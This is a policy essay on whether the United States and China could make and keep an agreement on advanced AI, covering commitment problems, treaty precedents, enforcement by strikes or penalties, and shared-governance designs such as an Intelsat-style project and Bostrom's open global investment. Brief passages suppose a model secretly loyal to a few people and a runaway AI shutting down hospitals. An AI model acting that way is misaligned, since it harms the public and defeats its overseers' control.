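Countries can often make each other keep agreements by threatening to retaliate, but this works only if a country that is cheated can still retaliate. Fearon compares the worst case to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel. Neither can trust the other not to shoot him in the back, because he would be dead and unable to retaliate. A country that built superintelligence in secret might also leave its rival unable to retaliate.

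### The side that is behind

China is behind in AI, so without an agreement it has the most reason to worry about a sudden American leap. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that Beijing might accept an American superintelligence if it could be sure that Washington would share the benefits and not use the technology to crush other countries. But nobody could enforce such a promise.

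In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) give two reasons to doubt that a country would keep its promises. The rewards for breaking a promise could grow enormously once the country had superintelligence. Its intentions could also change, because a new president might want different things or the same president might be tempted by new power. Beijing could therefore infer little about how the United States would act in 2035 from a promise it made in 2027, even a sincere one.

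Under Plan A, the United States' advantage over China would shrink each year, so a president who expected the deal to fail eventually would have a reason to leave early. China could promise not to exploit its new strength, but that promise would be no easier to enforce than the deal itself. Forethought worries that if the deal collapsed after China had caught up, China could use its industrial advantage to become dominant.

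The reward for cheating would also grow. Plan A lets compute increase about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, and it estimates that each tenfold increase would make AI's rapid self-improvement about five times as fast. Forethought calculates that a leap to superintelligence that would have taken a year could take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Powell's work warns about this kind of sudden shift.

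Even so, a preventive attack seems unlikely. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) think the probability of war is low and that a country would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* points out that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

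Fearon doubts that AI will shift power as much as his model requires. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that a country with well-protected nuclear forces could still destroy some of an attacker's cities, for example by smuggling in small bombs, even if the attacker had AGI and a nearly perfect missile shield. A weaker nuclear power would therefore never have to accept terrible peace terms.

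This is reassuring only if leaders believe it. In the same collection, Karl Mueller writes that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more than what it can actually do. Clark (2025) argues in *Import AI 430* that teaching policymakers how powerful AI may become could therefore make war more likely.

But partial reassurance may be enough. Patell and Guest note that Beijing is unlikely to be certain that a decisive advantage is possible, that America is about to get one, or that America would use it to destroy China. An American promise would only have to lower those fears enough to make an attack seem not worth the risk, and to hold until circumstances changed. The commitment problem is more likely to lead governments to refuse to sign, hide some chips or leave a deal early than to lead to an attack.

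### Five precedents

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed the Baruch Plan. An international authority would control the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry everywhere, and no country could veto punishments for cheating. America would give up its own bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted countries to ban and destroy the bombs first. Neither side gave way, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

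Governments can share a goal and still fail to agree on who gives up what first. Beijing has a similar complaint about Amodei's proposal, which asks for China's cooperation while tightening controls on its access to chips. But America had a nuclear monopoly in 1946, whereas China now trails it in AI by months and has frontier developers of its own. Both countries have something to give up at the same time, which makes a fair exchange easier to design.

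The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union helped to sponsor the treaty, then secretly built a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. AI research resembles biology because the same work can serve peaceful and forbidden purposes and a small laboratory can hide it, though training a frontier model is harder to hide. The convention was easy to sign because the United States had already given up its biological weapons, which it considered of little military use, whereas nobody thinks frontier AI has little military use.

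The INF Treaty of 1987 had good inspections, but they couldn't keep either side interested in the agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles, and each country's inspectors visited the other's sites for 13 years and confirmed that the missiles were gone. The United States later accused Russia of deploying a banned missile and left the treaty in 2019. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined, was free to build the same weapons.

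A US-China deal on AI could face the same trouble if a third country caught up while the other two held back. The deal would probably be harder to keep than the INF Treaty, because a company that stops training better models loses income every day and can resume quickly, while a ballistic missile earns no money and takes years to replace.

The Montreal Protocol did much better at keeping countries in. Its members restricted trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with countries that stayed out, so refusing to join meant losing customers and suppliers. Poorer members got ten extra years to comply and money from a fund that has provided more than $4 billion. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. Access to advanced chips could be used the same way in an AI agreement, as Belfield proposes, and this would probably work on most countries. It would work less well on China, which makes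 its own chips, and couldn't be used against the United States, which controls much of the supply. Chemical companies also had substitutes to sell, whereas a government that wants superintelligence for military dominance will find no harmless substitute for it.

ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France, is the best precedent for building something jointly. It grew out of a 1985 meeting between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, and its members now include the United States, China, Russia and the European Union. They make different parts of the machine and share what they learn. Russia remained a member after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. But the project is many years late, with research now due to begin in the mid-2030s. Members of a joint AI laboratory would also be tempted to copy the model and leave. ITER's members have never faced a comparable temptation, because fusion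 still offers no quick profit or military advantage and a departing member could not take the reactor with it.

### Could better terms solve these problems?

Staged concessions are the best answer to the argument that neither government would sign. Friedman criticises Plan A but would accept a gradual agreement with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side could reverse. Suppose China opened a tenth of its large data centres to inspectors and America relaxed a tenth of its chip controls in return. If either cheated, the other would lose only what it had conceded at that stage. The presidents would also have something modest to show their critics at home, and, unlike in 1946, neither country would have to make all its concessions first.

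Staging can also help an agreement last. Fearon finds that a rising country may avoid being attacked by transferring some of its new strength to its rival. In classical European diplomacy, powers that gained territory were expected to let others gain some too. But this works best when power can move in small amounts. If a laboratory went from ordinary AI to superintelligence in two weeks, the two governments would have no time for the next stage.

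Plan A relies more on the threat to destroy a cheater's data centres, and Forethought explains why this might not deter cheating. If the United States broke the deal, China could destroy American data centres, but America would then destroy China's. To stop each other from rebuilding quickly, they would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the economy. China might prefer to join the race, so the fear of retaliation that prevents a nuclear attack could here protect the cheater from punishment.

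It may also be unclear when to act, as with deterrence by sabotage. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* points out that in the plan's own list of possible disasters, the monitoring works but the people in charge explain away the warnings.

Forethought suggests that reliable AI systems could bomb the data centres without human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but one false alarm could ruin two economies. Automating the attack would also contradict the rule about human involvement in military decisions that Bessent says Trump and Xi accepted in Shenzhen. Smaller penalties are safer and easier to believe. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Brundage recommends a range of penalties, from losing access to chips through tariffs and financial sanctions to military threats, each with a clear trigger. These penalties could discourage minor cheating, but they probably wouldn't deter a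 government that thought it was about to win everything.

It may be better to reduce what a cheater could gain. Forethought leans toward limiting new data centres and letting software improve slowly, which is the reverse of Plan A. Its reason is that governments could always add compute later but would be very reluctant to destroy it. Forethought accepts that better software is harder to keep from secret projects, and that relying on more compute is probably a safer way to build capable AI. The choice is close, but being able to change course later is a good reason to start with less compute.

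A shared stake could give both countries something to lose. Patell and Guest consider an escrow in which the United States would deposit assets and forfeit them if it used AI to threaten another country's survival. The deposit would have to be worth more than the gain from making such a threat, but a trillion dollars might mean little to a country with superintelligence.

A joint laboratory would address the commitment problem more directly than the other proposals, since neither country would expect to fall behind. But it would also be among the hardest to get signed, because the United States would have to give up its lead at the start.

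A disaster could change what both governments are willing to sign. If a runaway AI model shut down hospitals in both countries, the governments might care more about their shared losses than about gaining an edge over each other, and 67 senators might support a treaty they would have rejected a month earlier. But the same disaster could convince generals that AI was too powerful to leave to the other side, especially if each country blamed the other. Neither government has so far responded to the Hugging Face break-in, a much smaller shock, by offering limits on frontier AI.

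Fear also fades, and a treaty signed in a panic would still face the commitment problem once AI began to shift power again. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 led the United States and the Soviet Union to set up a hotline and sign a partial ban on nuclear tests within a year, but both went on building nuclear weapons for decades. They agreed on the test ban so quickly because their diplomats had been negotiating one since 1958.

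## Who would control a shared system, and who would benefit?

If the United States and China signed and kept an agreement to build advanced AI together, they could gain power that nobody else could check. In a race, each would at least have the other as a rival. Some critics of centralised AI projects therefore think a successful one could be worse than the competition it replaced.

### The danger of a single project

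Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains how the first project to build AGI could become something like a world government without anyone planning it:

1. The project has to decide whom its AI obeys when the written rules are unclear or need changing. The obvious choice is the project's own board.
2. If AGI quickly leads to superintelligence, the board controls a system that could automate nearly the whole economy, build an army and disarm other countries.
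3. The board could still give power back, for example by publishing the model's weights, but nobody could force it to.

Other countries would have to act early. They could threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment unless the leader shared its model. Forethought accepts that such threats would be less likely to work against a coalition, which would have more military power, fewer potential enemies and perhaps control of the whole chip supply chain. They would be especially unlikely to work against a US-China project, because the two countries best able to resist a takeover would be running it.

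Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers a merger of Western projects, but much of its argument also applies to a joint project with China. Competing developers have the skill and the motive to expose one another's misconduct. With only one project, fewer outsiders could discover that a model was secretly loyal to a handful of people. Competition also pushes companies to sell good models widely and cheaply. A single project could promise to do the same, but it could break that promise without losing customers to a competitor.

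The two governments would watch each other, but mostly to protect themselves. If both wanted to read their own citizens' conversations with AI, neither would have much reason to stop the other.

### What a race could leave behind

A race could put the same power in even fewer hands. Rodriguez and Cox recall that *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's earlier scenario, ended in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Forethought expects a winning company's AI to answer to the chief executive or to the board and largest shareholders, whom the chief executive might outwit or ignore. If a single government won, its leader would have no partner able to object. With several governments in charge, the others could resist if one became more authoritarian.

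This reply works better for a group of democracies than for a partnership between the United States and China, because China is already a one-party state. Forethought prefers democracies partly for this reason. It cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 percent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. In the countries most likely to join its project, the figure was 31 percent, which is still a sizable minority.

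Whether a joint project or a race is more dangerous depends on whether the race would have a single winner. If rivals keep catching up within months, a race leaves power divided, and a legal monopoly like MAGIC's would concentrate it unnecessarily. If the first superintelligence pulls far ahead, the winner of the race holds power alone. Forethought guessed in a 2024 note, with great uncertainty, that merging Western projects would do more harm than good, but in 2026 it published work that tentatively favours an international project. The short leads of recent years count against creating a monopoly now, but they are weak evidence of what would happen after AI began to improve itself.

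### Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) uses Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites, as its model. The United States led in the technology and could have built the network alone. According to the paper, the US invited other countries to join because it wanted to win over the developing world during the Cold War. Congress committed the country to a global system in 1962, and the founders signed an interim agreement in 1964.

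Votes depended on how much each country used the system. The United States began with 60.1 percent and could never fall below 50.5 percent, but important decisions also needed 12.5 percent from other members. For some of these, such as budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 percent after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together held 8.5 percent, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but couldn't block them on their own. A permanent agreement capped the American share at 40 percent in 1973.

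Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this design to AI, while warning that its details are almost certainly wrong. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI, and members would need the project's approval for any other training run above 10^27 operations.

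The United States would own 52 percent of the project, and the other founders would share 15 percent. Another 10 percent would go to all countries that obeyed the limit on training. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23 percent, but only countries could vote. A simple majority would settle most questions. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights or choosing the principles it follows, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders.

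In a hypothetical split of the votes, the United States has 52 percent, the other founders 15 percent, China 12 percent, India 6 percent and everyone else 15 percent.

| Decision | Countries in favour | Votes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | United States | 52% | Passes |
| Major | United States and all other founders | 67% | Passes |
| Major | United States and China | 64% | Fails |
| Major | United States, China and India | 70% | Fails, because only one founder agrees |
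| Any | Everyone except the United States | 48% | Fails |

The fourth case shows why the founders' consent matters. If it were not required, the United States could release a model with Chinese and Indian support over the objections of Britain, Japan and every other founder. Yet Forethought's draft treaty requires only two-thirds of the votes, without the founders' consent.

Non-voting shares create another problem, because they could let the United States make every major decision alone. If companies and individuals bought the whole 23 percent, and only the other 77 percent carried votes, the United States would hold 52/77 of the votes, or 67.5 percent. Any real treaty should include the founders' rule, because the allies could otherwise lose their influence through ordinary share sales.

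Investors would receive profits in proportion to their stakes. The 10 percent for law-abiding countries would be spread thinly. If the project made a hypothetical $1 trillion a year, these countries would share $100 billion, half divided equally between countries and half by population. With 190 countries and 8 billion people, a country of 10 million would receive about $33 per person, and one of 1.4 billion about $6. Even if profits reached $30 trillion, the worldwide windfall that Graylin thinks investors are wrong to expect, the average would be $375 per person. That would matter a great deal in the poorest countries but would replace few lost wages in Europe.

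The smaller founders would have physical protections as well as votes. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If the technology allowed, each founder would hold part of the encrypted model, and nobody could unlock it without two-thirds of them. These measures could still work even if an American president ignored a vote. But the project has to unlock a model to run it, which might give whoever controls the building a chance to copy it.

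The founders would renegotiate the arrangement within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. With satellites, everyone expected the American advantage to shrink, so delaying the final negotiations helped the allies. AGI could instead widen that advantage, leaving the United States with less need for the allies' agreement when the talks began.

China would not be a founder, because Forethought assumes that Washington would refuse. It could buy shares and vote as an ordinary member, and Forethought keeps Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join. If China stayed out and kept training frontier models, members would cut it off from AI-related trade. To join, Beijing would have to give up its independent frontier projects in return for a minority vote in an organisation that the United States could run day to day. The proposed joint lab would offer China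 much more, including an equal split of compute.

### Open global investment

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) that one or more ordinary companies build AGI and that people, funds and governments around the world buy shares in them on the stock market. He argues that today's industry already comes close to this, so governments could begin without a new treaty or a huge public budget.

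Shareholders would influence the company through their votes, while the government of its home country, probably the United States, would regulate it and could stop dangerous work. Shares might come in three classes, carrying 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. Anyone could buy the one-vote shares, but the others might be open only to citizens of countries that accepted rules for responsible AI. The founders and other important parties could receive the 1,000-vote shares.

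How shares were divided between those classes could matter more than who owned the company. Suppose a company had 90 shares of the first class, 9 of the second and 1 of the third, all paying the same dividend. The three classes would carry 90, 90 and 1,000 votes, or 1,180 in total. Chinese investors who bought 20 ordinary shares would receive 20 percent of the dividends but have 1.7 percent of the votes. The owner of the single founder's share would receive 1 percent of the dividends and have 85 percent of the votes.

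The profits would go to people with money to invest, although governments would take some in tax. Bostrom uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything, to compare this with an American national project. He estimates about 0.96 for the national project, even if every American had an equal stake, and 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide. Both are extremely unequal. Governments, charities and pension funds could buy shares for people who can't afford them, but the poorest governments have little to invest either.

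One reader of Bostrom's paper objected that it would legitimise an enormous windfall for founders and early investors who had made the world less safe. Bostrom replied that governments should be reluctant to confiscate what people earned under existing rules, but could add higher tax rates for gigantic fortunes. Such taxes would help address the windfall but do much less about the founders' voting power.

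Bostrom relies on property law to protect minority shareholders. Congress can override a treaty by passing a later law, but the US Constitution requires the government to compensate owners when it takes private property, and foreign owners can sue for that compensation. Britain learned how weak a political promise could be after it helped the United States build the atomic bomb. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in writing to continue full cooperation after the war, but the United States ended it in 1946.

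Another of Bostrom's examples shows the limits of compensation. The United States took the Black Hills from the Sioux in 1876–77, breaking a treaty. In 1980 the Supreme Court awarded the Sioux about $100 million, which they have refused because they want the land. A country that lost its say over superintelligence might also see money as no substitute, especially if it came a century later.

Bostrom therefore adds protections that don't depend on a court. The company could put some data centres abroad, where other governments could seize them if Washington broke its word. Several countries could also hold digital keys and send regular messages that keep the data centres running. If nine countries held keys and the data centres needed messages from at least four, any six governments could shut the company down, but no single government could. This design is better than giving each founder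 its own kill switch, and an Intelsat for AGI could adopt it.

China and its citizens could buy shares, perhaps up to 20 percent for any one country. Bostrom hopes that Chinese investors would then have something to lose from sabotage or a reckless race. He admits that this isn't enough to make a rival country give up its own projects, because the United States could still refuse to sell that country the finished AI. The US government can also block foreign investments or restrict investors' voting rights, and it would have to relax those powers considerably. The Chinese government might worry about officials whose personal wealth depended on an American company.

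Bostrom's plan works with either one company or several. With several, rivals could expose each other's abuses and customers would have a choice, but much of the pressure to race would remain. Shareholders who owned a little of every company might care less about which one came first, though managers and governments would probably still care.

### The countries outside the two powers

Most countries would have little influence under either design unless they bargained together. They do have leverage, because the United States depends on allies more for AI than it did for satellites. Forethought suggests these allies could threaten to withhold chipmaking machines, sell them to China or close their markets to American AI. South Korea's memory chips and the Gulf states' energy could add to the pressure. But the threat to withhold equipment weakens once America has enough chips to build AGI,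 so these countries would have to make it early.

A worldwide limit on AI training would need customs officers to stop smuggled chips and local authorities to admit inspectors. Governments that had no part in writing the rules would have less reason to enforce them. The original Intelsat negotiations offer a precedent for governments seeking more influence over the rules, since the Europeans negotiated as a bloc to strengthen their position.

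So far, Washington and Beijing have mostly talked to each other. García Herrero (2026) wrote after their September summit, in *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, that the rest of the world, including Europe, "is not part of the conversation". America may also demand that other countries choose a side. Qi and Yin (2026) recount, in *US AI take-sides push risks tech split, seen as futile gamble*, a Reuters report on a draft State Department letter. The letter would tell dozens of countries that they could not join an American-led AI coalition if they also signed up to China's framework. That would create a problem for Kazakhstan, which has accepted offers from both.

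Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match the United States or China on its own, but that together middle powers can keep some real choice. According to Common Dreams, countries at a February 2026 summit in New Delhi made a more basic request, for inclusive and accessible AI.

Access to AI could mean only permission to buy a finished model. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) describes a choice between dependency and weakness. A country can run its hospitals and ministries on a foreign model and depend on an owner who could copy its data and degrade or cut off the service, or it can refuse the model and risk falling behind economically and militarily.

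Open-weight models reduce the dependency but don't guarantee access to the next model. Abecassis and colleagues expect security agencies to press companies to withhold the most capable models. Licences can also restrict use, as Meta's Llama terms do by banning most military uses. Sharing a finished model benefits other countries, especially those that could never train one, but the owner still decides what to build next and who may use it.

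### Control, income, access and safety knowledge

A country can receive one kind of benefit without the others. The table shows what each arrangement would offer a country that was neither one of the two powers nor a member of the founding group.

| Arrangement | Control | Income | Access | Safety knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint US-China lab | None | None promised | None promised | None promised |
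| Intelsat for AGI | A small vote if it buys shares | Part of the reserved 10%, plus returns on any shares | Cheap but restricted | None promised |
| Open global investment | A small vote if it buys shares | Dividends on its shares | As a customer, if the home government allows | None promised |
| Plan A | Little | A share | Yes | Yes, through published research |
| Open-weight release | Over its own copy only | None directly | Yes, if it has the chips | Some, from studying the model |
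| Published safety research | None | None | None | Yes |

Control is the hardest of these to obtain and does the most to protect the rest. An owner can raise prices, cancel dividends or withdraw a model, and a country without a vote or a key to the data centres can do little about it. Under either ownership design, shared keys would probably protect smaller members best, because a vote is only useful if the majority respects it.

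Safety knowledge is much easier to share, because it becomes a public good once someone publishes it. A published test for dangerous behaviour would let a health ministry in Nairobi or Jakarta check a foreign model before using it. Countries other than the United States and China could reasonably ask for such tests without waiting for the two powers to agree on anything else. These countries would still need trained people and enough access to the models to run the tests.
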